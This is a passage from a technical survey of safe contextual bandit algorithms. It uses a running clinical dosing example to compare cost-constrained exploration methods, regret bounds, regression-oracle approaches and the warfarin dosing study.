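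Agrawal and Devanur prove regret of order $(\mathrm{OPT}/B+1)\,d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, where OPT is the best achievable total reward and $B$ is the budget. The algorithm requires a rough estimate of how much reward a unit of budget is worth, which it obtains during an initial period of pure exploration. This requires the budget to exceed $d\,T^{3/4}$. With 5 features and 10,000 patients, that means a budget of 5,000 adverse events, far more than any clinic would accept. *Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (2022) does not need this estimate and somewhat relaxes the budget condition, but it requires a finite set of contexts.

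Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints*, describe the method as a repeated game. One algorithm chooses actions to maximize reward minus weighted costs, and the other shifts weight toward the constraint most at risk of being violated. If both have low regret in this game, their average play approaches an equilibrium, and with suitably scaled weights the equilibrium solves the original problem. A designer can therefore replace either algorithm without redoing the whole proof. Slivkins and colleagues choose actions with a regression oracle, meaning any method that fits rewards and costs to data. They also allow constraints that set a minimum for a total, and their algorithm doesn't have to stop when a budget runs out.

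Their main guarantee bounds both the regret and the excess over the budget by order

$$\frac TB\cdot\frac1\zeta\cdot\sqrt T,$$

leaving out logarithms and the size of the model. Here $\zeta$ is the fraction by which some policy stays under the budget. The standard dose uses 0.04 of the allowed 0.05, so $\zeta=0.2$ and the factor before $\sqrt T$ is 100. With an allowance of 0.10 it would be about 17. For 1,000 patients and the tighter budget, the bound comes to about 3,200 events, which is more than the number of patients. It becomes informative only over much longer runs. A variant that aims slightly below the budget has no excess at all and the same order of regret, provided that the budget grows in proportion to $T$ and the margin $\zeta$ is a positive constant.

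Slivkins and colleagues also show why these results need contexts that come from a stable population. Suppose patients in the first half of the year would benefit moderately from the new dose, and those in the second half will benefit either greatly or hardly at all. The clinic can't know whether to spend its budget now or save it. Whatever it does, it may lose a share of the achievable reward that does not shrink as the number of patients grows.

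### Savings that pay for a cluster of harm

The main criticism of limits on a running total is that they allow harm to later patients when earlier ones were treated carefully. After 1,000 patients on the standard dose, the clinic has 50 more recoveries than the constraint requires. It could then give the next 111 patients a dose that cures nobody and still meet the constraint in every round. Better early results would allow even more harm. If the first 1,000 patients had received a dose that cures 60 percent, the clinic could give the useless dose to the next 333.

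Conservative Linear UCB would not use all of that credit, because with the clinic's confidence interval it drops a dose after 25 failures in a row. But the credit could let it give a useless dose to 25 consecutive patients, when it would otherwise have spread those trials over 250 patients. Several useless doses would make the run longer.

The dual variable in a primal-dual method cannot fall below zero, which limits how much unused allowance can build up during a long period without adverse events. With the plain update, the excess over the allowance in any stretch of rounds is at most the increase in the dual variable over those rounds, divided by $\eta$. Adverse events can still cluster within this limit. In the clinic's example, the first 42 patients have about 8 adverse events, when the allowance for 42 patients is 2.

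Such clusters matter to the clinic because each loss falls on a different patient. Takemura (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits*, argues that safety and fairness often require good enough rewards in each round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's reward in that round, and Pacchiano and colleagues limit the cost in each round.

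Under a stage-wise limit on reward, the clinic could not give the new dose with certainty, because its worst-case reward of 0 is below 0.45. If the limit applied to the expected reward of a randomized policy, the clinic could give the new dose with probability 0.10, since $0.9\times0.50=0.45$. This matches the one trial in ten that the running total allows at the start, but the clinic could not save unused trials for later.

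## Exploring under a cost limit at every round

A learner with a cost limit at every round cannot offset a high-cost round with low-cost ones, so it must establish that each decision is safe before making it. The algorithms for this problem share one design. They are pessimistic about cost, so they consider only the certified set, which contains the decisions that would meet the limit under every model in the confidence set. They then choose among these decisions optimistically with respect to reward. The certified set grows as new data shrink the confidence set.

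The safe action is in the certified set from the start. Pacchiano and colleagues call such an action absolutely necessary, because the limit already applies in the first round, when the learner has no data.

### Why a hard limit blocks unrelated actions

At first, the clinic's certified set contains only the standard dose. For all the clinic knows, the new dose could harm everyone, so a hard limit on the action itself forbids it. The clinic learns nothing about the new dose from giving the standard one, so its worst-case estimate for the new dose never improves and it can never try it. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that, for this reason, no algorithm can solve the hard version of the problem when the actions are unrelated.

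A learner can use intermediate actions to learn about an untested action while staying within the limit. An action set is star-convex around the safe action if it contains the line segment from the safe action to every other action. Suppose the clinic can give any dose between the standard and the new one, and the adverse-event rate rises linearly between them. A dose that goes a fraction $\gamma$ of the way has a rate of $0.04+\gamma(c-0.04)$, where $c$ is the unknown rate of the new dose. Even if $c$ were 1, a step of $\gamma=1/16$ would stay within the limit of 0.10. Outcomes at that dose then narrow the range of possible values for $c$, which permits a larger step.

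Small steps are safe but give little information. At $\gamma=1/16$, the change in the event rate is 16 times smaller than at the full new dose, while the noise is about the same, so the clinic would need roughly 256 times as many patients to estimate $c$ as precisely. The guarantee also depends entirely on the event rate changing linearly with the dose. If harm begins abruptly above some threshold, the small steps look harmless until the dose crosses it.

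Randomization avoids both problems by relaxing the limit to cover only the policy's expected cost. Giving the full new dose to 1 patient in 16 has the same expected cost as giving everyone the small step, but each of those patients shows the dose's full effect. The clinic then needs only 16 times as many patients. Randomization also works when costs are nonlinear. Pacchiano and colleagues note that under a hard limit, a nonlinear problem can contain safe actions that the learner can never safely explore.

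### Working out a safe mixture

Let $U$ be the upper bound on the new dose's adverse-event rate. If the clinic gives the new dose with probability $p$ and the standard dose otherwise, the expected cost is at most $pU+(1-p)c_0$. The largest probability that keeps this within the limit is

$$p=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\tau-c_0}{U-c_0}\Big\}.$$

With an upper bound of 0.22, this is $0.06/0.18$, or one third. With a bound of 0.13, it is $0.06/0.09$, or two thirds. The table shows how long the clinic would take to reach each stage if it used the confidence interval from its first example and the observed adverse-event rate stayed at 0.06.

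| Upper bound $U$ | Probability of the new dose | Patients given the new dose so far | All patients so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.21 | 100 | 770 |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | 290 | 1,400 |
| 0.13 | 0.67 | 1,600 | 4,100 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 5,300 | 8,400 |

The first 100 trials are slow because the clinic has to assume the dose could be very dangerous. After that, each trial lowers the bound on how dangerous it could be, so the next one can come sooner.

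With more than two actions, the learner has to choose which ones to mix. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for unrelated actions, Optimism-Pessimism Bandit, solves a small linear program in each round to maximize the policy's optimistic reward while keeping its pessimistic cost under the limit. Some optimal solution always uses at most two actions, so the learner can check each action alone and every pair. With $m$ separate cost limits, some optimal solution uses at most $m+1$ actions.

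### The patient who draws the new dose

A mixture keeps the average risk within the limit, but patients randomly assigned the new dose face a higher risk. If the upper bound on the new dose's risk is 0.22, about 100 of every 300 patients would receive it. As many as 22 of those 100 could have adverse events, compared with 4 if they had received the standard dose.

One defence is that every patient faces the same risk before the draw, as in a randomized trial whose participants have agreed to random assignment. But a trial randomizes because nobody yet knows which treatment is better, and the learner may keep randomizing after this is known. Suppose the new dose cures 60 percent of patients and causes adverse events in 20 percent. The best policy within the limit gives the new dose with probability $0.06/0.16=0.375$ indefinitely. A learner that settles on this policy adds no further regret,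 but it gives three patients in eight a dose that the clinic knows exceeds the limit.

The clinic could instead use mixtures only for exploration, and drop the new dose once its lowest plausible adverse-event rate exceeds 0.10. If the true rate were 0.20, dropping it would take about 770 patients on the new dose. About 154 of them would have adverse events, compared with 31 on the standard dose. The clinic could also refuse to draw any dose whose upper bound is above, say, 0.25. It would then need outside evidence, such as an earlier trial, to begin, because without data the upper bound is 1.

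### The linear algorithm step by step

Pacchiano and colleagues propose Linear Constraint Linear UCB (LC-LUCB) for a hard limit on the cost of each chosen action. They assume that reward and cost are linear in the features, with separate unknown parameters, and that the action sets are star-convex around the safe action.

In each round, the algorithm first fits the reward and cost parameters by regularized least squares. It already knows the cost of the safe action, so it only has to estimate the cost in the other directions of the feature space. Write $\phi_0$ for the features of the safe action, $\phi$ for those of another action, and $\phi^\perp$ for the part of $\phi$ at right angles to $\phi_0$. The pessimistic cost is

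$$U_t(\phi)=\frac{\phi^\top\phi_0}{\|\phi_0\|^2}\,c_0+\hat\mu_t^\top\phi^\perp+\rho_t^c\,\|\phi^\perp\|_{(V_t^\perp)^{-1}},$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the fitted cost parameter, $V_t^\perp$ records the data in the remaining directions, and $\rho_t^c$ is the radius of the cost confidence set. The three terms are the known part of the cost, the estimated part and a margin for uncertainty. For the safe action itself, the last two terms vanish and the formula gives exactly $c_0$.

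The algorithm then keeps the actions with $U_t(\phi)\le\tau$. Among these it takes the one with the highest optimistic reward,

$$\hat\theta_t^\top\phi+\alpha_r\,\rho_t\,\|\phi\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

observes the reward and cost, and repeats. The only change from the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule, apart from the restriction to certified actions, is the factor $\alpha_r$, which makes the bonus larger.

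Finding the best certified action can be intractable even when the action set is convex. It is easy when the set consists of finitely many line segments starting at the safe action. The score is convex, so its maximum over the certified part of each segment lies at one of the two ends, and the algorithm searches each segment for the last certified point. A version for randomized policies applies the same formulas to the policy's average features, but its optimization can be intractable even for these sets.

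If the clinic did not know the exact rates for the standard dose, it could first give everyone that dose until it had estimated $1-r_0$ and $\tau-c_0$ well enough, where $r_0$ is the dose's recovery rate. With the clinic's numbers, this adds regret of order $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$, which is about 139, times a logarithm.

### Why the reward bonus must be larger

Ordinary optimism works because the best action is always available, so the chosen action's score is at least as high as the best action's true reward. Under a cost limit, the best safe action may not be certified as safe yet. The learner can then settle on a worse action and never collect the data needed to certify the best one.

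Suppose the clinic also has a third dose with known rates. It cures 58 percent of patients and has an adverse-event rate of exactly 0.10. After 100 trials of the new dose, the upper bounds are 0.81 for recovery and 0.32 for adverse events, as in the clinic's first example. The clinic can give the new dose with probability 0.21, and the optimistic recovery rate of that mixture is

$$0.79\times0.50+0.21\times0.81\approx0.57 .$$

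The third dose scores higher, at 0.58, so the clinic gives it to everybody. It then gathers no more data on the new dose, so the bounds don't change. If the new dose cures 65 percent of patients with an adverse-event rate of 0.06, the clinic loses 7 recoveries per 100 patients forever.

A larger bonus prevents this. Let $w$ be the uncertainty in the best action's cost. Its true cost is at most $\tau$, so its pessimistic cost is at most $\tau+2w$. Moving only a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from the safe action to the best one is therefore certified whenever

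$$\gamma\le\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2w}.$$

This partial action gives up $(1-\gamma)\Delta$ of the reward, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the best action and the safe one. The enlarged bonus adds at least $\gamma(\alpha_r-1)w$ to its score. At the largest certified $\gamma$, the added bonus covers the loss if

$$\alpha_r\ \ge\ 1+\frac{2\Delta}{\tau-c_0}.$$

The uncertainty $w$ cancels, so one fixed factor works throughout the run. Pacchiano and colleagues do not assume the learner knows $\Delta$, so they replace it with its largest possible value, $1-r_0$. The chosen action's score is then always at least the true reward of the best safe action, and the usual regret proof applies.

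For the clinic, $\alpha_r$ is about 17.7, and a bonus that large makes the learner slow to drop bad actions. With the ordinary bonus, the learner needs about 175 trials to drop a dose that cures 30 percent of patients. With the enlarged bonus, it needs about 74,000. If the clinic could rule out in advance any recovery rate above 0.60, $\Delta$ could not exceed 0.10, so $\alpha_r$ would fall to 4.3 and the number of trials to about 3,900. With only the standard and new doses, the ordinary bonus is enough, because no third dose competes with the mixture.

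### How the safety gap affects regret

Up to logarithms, the regret of LC-LUCB is at most of order

$$\Big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Big)\,d\sqrt T .$$

The ratio is the largest possible improvement over the safe action's reward divided by the safety gap, which is how far the safe action's cost falls below the limit. For the clinic it is $0.50/0.06$, or about 8.3. The bound is therefore 9.3 times the one without a constraint, and reaching the same bound on average regret takes about 87 times as many patients. Tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.07 would double the ratio to 16.7. With several cost limits, the smallest safety gap determines the bound.

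One sentence in the paper describes learning as harder when this ratio is smaller, but the theorems imply the opposite. The simulations agree with the theorems. In a problem with four unrelated actions and a safe action of zero cost, regret grew as the cost limit fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that meets the constraint, there is a problem in which its regret over a long enough run is at least

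$$\max\Big\{\frac{d\sqrt T}{8e^2},\ \frac{1-r_0}{21(\tau-c_0)^2}\Big\}.$$

For the clinic, the second term is only about 7 recoveries, but it would be about 240 with a safety gap of 0.01. If the gap is as small as $1/\sqrt T$, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner may never improve on average.

The upper and lower bounds do not match. The safety gap multiplies $\sqrt T$ in the upper bound, but in the lower bound it adds an amount that does not grow with $T$. A clinic with many patients might therefore lose much less than the upper bound suggests. The clinic would still need to run a simulation with its own rates.

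### Other ways to reach an uncertified best action

In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) propose Safe-LUCB, an algorithm that explores first instead of enlarging the exploration bonus. It starts with random actions from a small set that is safe for every parameter of the permitted size, then chooses optimistically among the actions it has certified as safe. The reward and the constraint share one unknown parameter in their model, so the learner can estimate the constraint without observing a cost.

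The required length of the first phase depends on how far the best action lies below the limit, a distance Amani and colleagues call the "safety gap". If the gap is positive and known, a first phase of order $\log T$ rounds is enough to confirm that the best action is within the limit, and total regret is of order $\sqrt T$. Halving the gap makes the phase about four times as long. If the gap is zero or unknown, their regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this bound is about 464, compared with 100 when the gap is positive and known. The worse case is likely in a clinic, because when a stronger dose cures more people, the best permitted dose tends to lie exactly on the limit.

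Thompson sampling explores by drawing a random parameter from a distribution around the learner's estimate, rather than by adding an optimistic bonus, and takes the action that would be best if that parameter were true. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) restricts this choice to the certified set and proves regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the same as for Thompson sampling without a constraint. The paper also reports that the randomness expands the certified set faster than optimistic methods do. In simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, LC-LUCB had lower regret than the Thompson sampling method, and both methods met the limit. Each team's tests favour its own method, so a designer should try both on the problem at hand.

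*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) also randomizes the estimated constraint. It adds a random vector to the reward estimate and subtracts the same vector from each constraint estimate. With a fixed probability, the best action then appears both permitted and at least as good as it really is. The chosen action may be unsafe, so the learner moves it toward the known safe action until it is certified safe. The regret factor is $1+\Delta/(\tau-c_0)$, where $\Delta$ is the actual reward gap instead of its largest possible value. If the new dose cures 60 percent and meets the limit, the clinic's factor is 2.7 instead of 9.3. However, the bound grows with $d^{3/2}$ instead of $d$. Each round also takes less computation, because the optimization has linear constraints where earlier methods have curved ones.

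Gangrade and Saligrama offer variants that need no safe action, but these can exceed the limit. The total excess can grow as $\sqrt{d^3T}$, and rounds below the limit do not offset it. With 4 features and 10,000 patients, that would be about 800 expected adverse events above the limit, ignoring constants and logarithms. The limit itself allows 1,000, so this guarantee would not protect the clinic.

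A limit on reward relative to a baseline is easier to meet than a limit on cost. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it clears this limit by a margin known in advance, which is at least 0.05 when $\alpha=0.10$ and the baseline earns 0.50. Once the estimates are accurate enough in all directions, the certified set is guaranteed to contain the best action. The learner therefore falls back on the baseline only about $\log T$ times, whereas an earlier method had a bound of order $\sqrt T$.

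Repeating the baseline exactly would teach the learner nothing new, so it adds a small random change:

$$(1-\rho)\,x_b+\rho\,\zeta_t .$$

Here $x_b$ is the baseline action, $\zeta_t$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\rho$ is small enough to keep the reward above the limit. With the numbers above and a parameter of length at most 1, $\rho$ is about 0.03. In a simulation with a baseline reward of 0.50 and a limit of 0.40, the learner earned about 0.475 in the early rounds and never went below the limit. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses the same certified set and randomized fallback for a network of learners. Moradipari and colleagues also describe a modified algorithm that reduces regret to order $\sqrt T$ in the setting of Amani and colleagues.

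### Nonlinear costs

Many costs are not linear in any features that a designer could list. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, models nonlinear rewards and constraints with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process estimates the outcome of every action, and the uncertainty of that estimate, by assuming that similar actions have similar outcomes. The learner starts from actions known to be safe and repeatedly certifies their neighbours, so it cannot reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. Amani and colleagues describe such methods as promising in robotics, but note that SafeOpt and its 2018 successor came with guarantees of convergence and no regret bounds, which would limit how much reward the learner loses on the way to the best action.

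Pacchiano and colleagues extend their randomized method to general classes of functions. They measure the difficulty of a class by its eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which models that give the same predictions for all the earlier actions can still differ on the next one. For linear models it is about the number of features, but it can be far larger for other classes. Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 types of patient and the new dose harms at most one type. There are only 1,001 possible models, and the logarithm of that number is about 7, but the eluder dimension is 1,000 because the clinic can see safe outcomes in any number of types and still not know whether the dose harms the next one.

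Hu and colleagues remove the explicit eluder term with an algorithm called CS-UCCB. In each round it fits reward and cost functions to all past data, using any regression method with a known error bound. It then collects every cost function $c$ in the class that stays close to the fitted one $\hat c_t$ on the past data,

$$\sum_{i<t}\big(c(x_i,a_i)-\hat c_t(x_i,a_i)\big)^2\le B_t,$$

where $B_t$ comes from the regression method's error bound. A randomized policy is certified if its highest expected cost under any of these functions is at most $\tau$.

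The algorithm chooses the certified policy that maximizes the fitted reward plus two bonuses. The first favours actions that earlier policies would rarely have chosen for this kind of patient. The second is the uncertainty about the policy's cost, multiplied by $1/(\tau-c_0)$, which is 16.7 for the clinic. This second bonus serves the same purpose as the enlarged reward bonus in LC-LUCB, without requiring the safe action's reward to be known. With a finite set of actions, a fixed safety gap and suitably limited classes, regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

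The improvement is narrower than the title's phrase "eluder-dimension-free" suggests. The cost class must contain every average of its members, and its complexity must grow slowly as the required precision increases. Hu and colleagues show that these conditions already keep the eluder dimension of the cost class small. The improvement is larger for rewards, where the class need not contain the averages of its members. They also show that the cost class must meet some condition beyond being small to guarantee low regret. In the example with 1,000 types, averaging the models produces a class with 1,000 free parameters, so the clinic still has to learn about each type.

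CS-UCCB has two practical drawbacks. To compute the bonus for rarely chosen actions, it works out what every earlier policy would have done with the current patient, which takes about 50 million small optimizations over 10,000 patients. Its regret bound also assumes that patients come independently from one fixed population, an assumption that the bound for LC-LUCB doesn't need.

The algorithm switches permanently to the safe action if no cost function passes the test. This is a weak check on the model, because a fitted function that belongs to the class always passes, even if no function in the class describes the patients well.

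### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

The methods so far limit expected cost. For the limit on realized cost, Dragazis and Pacchiano propose an algorithm called High Probability Constrained UCB. In their safety condition, it replaces the patient's unknown full-dose toxicity with $\tilde c_t$, the highest value that the confidence set allows, and permits any dose $a$ with

$$g(a)\ \le\ \frac{\tau}{\tilde c_t+\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}} .$$

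As before, $g$ is the known dose-response curve and $\kappa$ bounds the noise. The patient gets the largest permitted dose if the optimistic estimate of the benefit is positive, and no dose otherwise.

Suppose the clinic's blood marker has a limit of 0.10 and noise of $\kappa=0.02$, and the clinic sets $\delta=0.05$. The margin for noise at full dose is then 0.049. If toxicity could be as high as 1 before the clinic has any data, the first patient gets a dose with $g(a)=0.10/1.049$, just under 10 percent of the full effect. If the highest plausible toxicity later falls to 0.12, the clinic can raise the dose to 59 percent of the full effect. Even a clinic that knew the toxicity was exactly 0.08 would have to stop at 78 percent, because it would still need the margin for noise.

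The regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ for a fixed limit, with a factor that grows as $1/\tau$. It does not depend on $\delta$, since the comparison policy has to keep the same margin.

Fast learning from such small doses depends on the model's assumption that the dose multiplies the noise as well as the effect. Dividing an observed cost by $g(a)$ then recovers the full-dose toxicity with the same amount of noise at any dose, so the learner gets as much information from a tiny dose as from a full one. Real measurement error doesn't shrink with the dose. If the error of a blood test stayed constant, dividing by 0.10 would make it ten times as large, and the clinic would need about 100 times as many patients for the same precision.

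In synthetic tests with 5 or 10 features and 10,000 rounds, realized costs exceeded the limit in 0.02 percent of rounds. A method that constrained only expected cost exceeded it in 13 to 24 percent of rounds, most often when the limit was tightest. The expected-cost method was not designed to control individual outcomes, so its higher violation rate does not show a defect. The violation rates also don't measure how much the wider margin reduced reward.

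Dragazis and Pacchiano also used NASA data on the ageing of lithium-ion batteries. The current corresponded to the dose, the voltage change was the reward and the temperature was the cost. A language model turned the records of the previous five time steps into a list of 2,048 numbers, which served as the context. They fitted linear reward and cost models to about half of the data, treated the fitted parameters as the true ones, and ran the algorithm on the remaining contexts.

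The learner's linear model was therefore correct by construction. The test shows that the algorithm can run with thousands of features, but not that a linear model predicts real battery temperatures well enough to keep them under a limit. They reported regret for this test but no violation rates. They did not test on clinical data, citing a shortage of large medical data sets with detailed patient records, and left this for future work.

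## Learning from fewer interactions

A learner can satisfy its safety constraint in every round and still need more patients than the clinic will ever treat. How many it needs depends on the number of actions and features, the noise in the outcomes, the richness of the model class and the rarity of the harm the clinic must rule out.

### From rates to patients

If single outcomes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an average over $n$ patients has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. For a dose that cures half of patients, $\sigma=0.5$, so the clinic needs 100 patients for a standard error of 0.05 and 400 for 0.025. With $K$ unrelated actions, the learner needs separate samples for each one, and the best possible regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. With a linear model of $d$ features, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, however many actions there are.

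For a general finite class $\mathcal F$ of models, with $K$ doses and $T$ patients, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal F|}$. Reaching the same average regret takes twice as many patients with a million models as with a thousand. With two doses and 1,000 models, an average regret of 0.05 takes about 5,500 patients, ignoring constants.

The constants matter a great deal. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, prove a bound that includes them:

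$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le4\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}}+8\sqrt{KT\log(2/\delta)} .$$

Here $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}$ is the total excess squared error of the model's predictions over all rounds, and it can be as low as $2\log|\mathcal F|$. At $\delta=0.05$ the same clinic would need about 730,000 patients. Rates like these are useful for comparing problems, but a clinic has to run simulations to find out how many patients to recruit.

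### Turning exploration into regression

Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm, SquareCB, leaves all the learning to a regression oracle, which is any procedure that predicts outcomes from contexts and actions. The oracle could be a linear model or a neural network. The bandit algorithm only converts the predictions into probabilities, using a rule that Abe and Long proposed in 1999 called inverse-gap weighting. If $\hat f(x,a)$ is the predicted reward and $\hat a$ is the action with the highest prediction, every other action gets probability

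$$p(a)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\big(\hat f(x,\hat a)-\hat f(x,a)\big)},$$

and $\hat a$ gets the rest. A larger $\gamma$ means less exploration. Suppose the clinic's model predicts recovery rates of 0.60 for the new dose, 0.58 for the third dose and 0.50 for the standard dose.

| $\gamma$ | New dose | Third dose | Standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
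| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An action's gap times its probability is at most $1/\gamma$, so exploration loses at most $(K-1)/\gamma$ in predicted reward per round. Each action is still chosen often enough to reveal a large error in its predicted reward. Leaving out constants, total regret is at most $KT/\gamma+\gamma\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}$. Setting $\gamma=\sqrt{KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}}$ makes the two terms equal and gives the $\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}}$ in the theorem. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that SquareCB is optimal for a class if its oracle is.

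SquareCB needs an online oracle, which must predict well on any sequence of patients, even one that an adversary picks. Efficient online oracles exist only for some classes of models. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, showed that ordinary least squares on a batch of past data is enough if patients come independently from one population. Their algorithm, FALCON, uses SquareCB's weighting, refits the model at the start of each epoch and raises $\gamma$ as data accumulate. With epochs that double in length, it refits 13 times over 10,000 patients. If the clinic knows the number of patients in advance, three refits, after patients 200, 2,000 and 6,324, are enough to keep regret at the best possible order.

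The theorem's choice of $\gamma$ is very cautious. With three doses, 1,000 models and $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma$ is about 1.4 after 8,192 patients, and the clinic would still give the three doses to 35, 33 and 32 percent of patients. A designer would want a larger $\gamma$, which the proof does not cover. The proof also assumes realizability. When the best model in the class is off by $\varepsilon$, the regret bound for SquareCB in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gains a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$. Averaged over patients, this term does not shrink as $T$ grows.

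Neither algorithm has a cost limit. Inverse-gap weighting gives every action some probability, including a dose that the clinic already knows to be dangerous. To exclude it, the clinic needs an upper bound on each patient's risk, which regression does not provide in general. Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that regression guarantees for a general function class hold only on average over contexts, so confidence intervals that shrink for each context are impossible. This is why Hu and colleagues needed extra conditions on the class of cost functions.

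### Many actions at once

If the clinic could set the dose to any of 1,000 values, the factor $K$ would make FALCON's bound useless. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, generalize FALCON to large action sets in a framework called OE2D. For each patient it chooses the probabilities $p$ that solve

$$\min_p\max_\lambda\Big\{\hat f(x,\lambda)-\hat f(x,p)+\frac1\gamma\,C(p,\lambda)\Big\}.$$

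Here $\lambda$ ranges over the choices that the learner wants to compete with, and $C(p,\lambda)$ is small when data collected with $p$ would give an accurate estimate of the value of $\lambda$. The solution has a high predicted reward and collects informative data on the alternatives, especially the most promising ones. Qin and Zhang call this solution an "exploitative F-design". Computing $C$ exactly can be hard, so they replace it with simpler upper bounds.

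In their main examples the minimum is $D/\gamma$ for some number $D$, and regret is of order $\sqrt{DT\log|\mathcal F|}$ with about $\log T$ refits. For unrelated actions $D=K$, and the method reduces to FALCON. If the reward is linear in 5 features of the dose, with coefficients that may differ from patient to patient, $D=5$. With 1,000 dose settings, the bound then requires 200 times fewer patients than if the doses were treated as unrelated. Alternatively, the designer can compare the learner only with policies that spread their choice over at least a fraction $h$ of the settings, which gives $D=1/h$. At $h=0.1$ the bound requires 100 times fewer patients, but if only a narrow range of doses works, the learner can match every such policy and still miss that range.

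The framework also tolerates corrupted outcomes. If an adversary corrupts up to $C$ of them, $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ in the bound becomes $C+\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$. With 1,000 models and $\delta=0.05$, 100 corrupted outcomes raise the number of patients elevenfold.

Qin and Zhang prove a separate regret bound for each context and suggest that it might help guarantee treatment quality for every patient. However, the bound depends on the model's error for that kind of patient, and the oracle controls this error only on average.

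### Sparse models and the warfarin study

A contextual bandit with many features needs fewer interactions if only a few of those features affect the outcome. *Online Decision Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* (Bastani and Bayati, 2020) uses the LASSO, a regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many of them to zero. Its algorithm, the LASSO Bandit, tries every action on a fixed schedule, uses these trials to discard clearly worse actions, and chooses among the rest with a model fitted to all the data. The penalty falls over time, so the model uses few features at first and more later.

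When only $s_0$ of $d$ features are relevant, regret over $T$ patients is of order $s_0^2(\log T+\log d)^2$. For 10,000 patients and 2 relevant features out of 1,000, this is about 1,000, ignoring constants, while $d\sqrt T$ is 100,000, which is more than the number of patients. The better rate assumes that patients come independently from one population and that few of them are near the point where two actions are equally good.

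Bastani and Bayati tested the algorithm on warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Too low a starting dose can lead to a stroke, and too high a dose to internal bleeding. Their data contained 93 features for each of 5,528 patients, along with the right dose, which doctors had eventually found. For each patient, the algorithm chose a low, medium or high dose and received feedback only on whether the choice was right. Doctors start everyone on the medium dose, which is right for 54 percent of patients.

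The doctors' dosing rule did best for the first 200 patients, and the LASSO Bandit did better after that. Three other bandit algorithms were still behind the doctors after 1,500 patients, and two of them were still behind near the end of the data.

| Right dose | Share of patients | Given low | Given medium | Given high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Medium | 54% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
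| High | 13% | 3% | 90% | 7% |

About 65 percent of patients got the right dose, 11 points more than under the doctors' rule. About 20 percent of patients moved from a wrong dose to the right one, while 9 percent moved from the right dose to a wrong one. Another 0.7 percent got a low dose when they needed a high one or the reverse, which never happens if everyone starts on a medium dose. Individual harm can be counted here because the right dose is known, which is rare. Jin and Egami's constraint with a limit of 5 percent would reject the policy.

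Bastani and Bayati acknowledge that the test has limits. Warfarin dosing is not a true bandit problem, since doctors eventually find the right dose whatever they start with. The trials on a fixed schedule might also be unethical in medicine. And the number of patients needed depends on details of the implementation. *Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) reran the test on the same data. There, the LASSO Bandit needed 90 patients to overtake the doctors, a new sparse method needed 40, and two of the older algorithms needed 180 and 220. Sparse methods came out ahead both times, but the LASSO Bandit's lead over the older algorithms shrank from more than sevenfold to about twofold.

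Earlier analysis of these data found that an ordinary linear model with all the features fits best, so the LASSO's advantage came from starting with a simple model rather than from true sparsity. Starting simple is risky when the omitted feature marks a small group in danger. An example is the dose that harms 50 percent of the tenth of patients with liver disease and 2 percent of the rest. If the regression minimizes the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, it drops liver disease whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.086. It would keep a condition with the same effect up to $\lambda=0.24$ if half of all patients had it. With liver disease dropped, the model predicts a risk of 0.068 for every patient, which is below the limit of 0.10.

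### Warm starts and borrowed priors

Starting with data from elsewhere can also reduce the number of patients needed. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) shows that, in the best case with two actions, the earlier data match the new setting and the learner has no regret. In the worst case, the earlier data rank the actions in the wrong order, and a standard optimistic learner does worse than if it had ignored the data.

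Suppose another hospital gave the new dose to 1,000 patients and 40 percent recovered, perhaps because its patients were sicker. The clinic's confidence interval then has an upper bound of 49 percent, below the standard dose's 50 percent, so the clinic never tries the new dose, even if it would cure 60 percent of the clinic's own patients.

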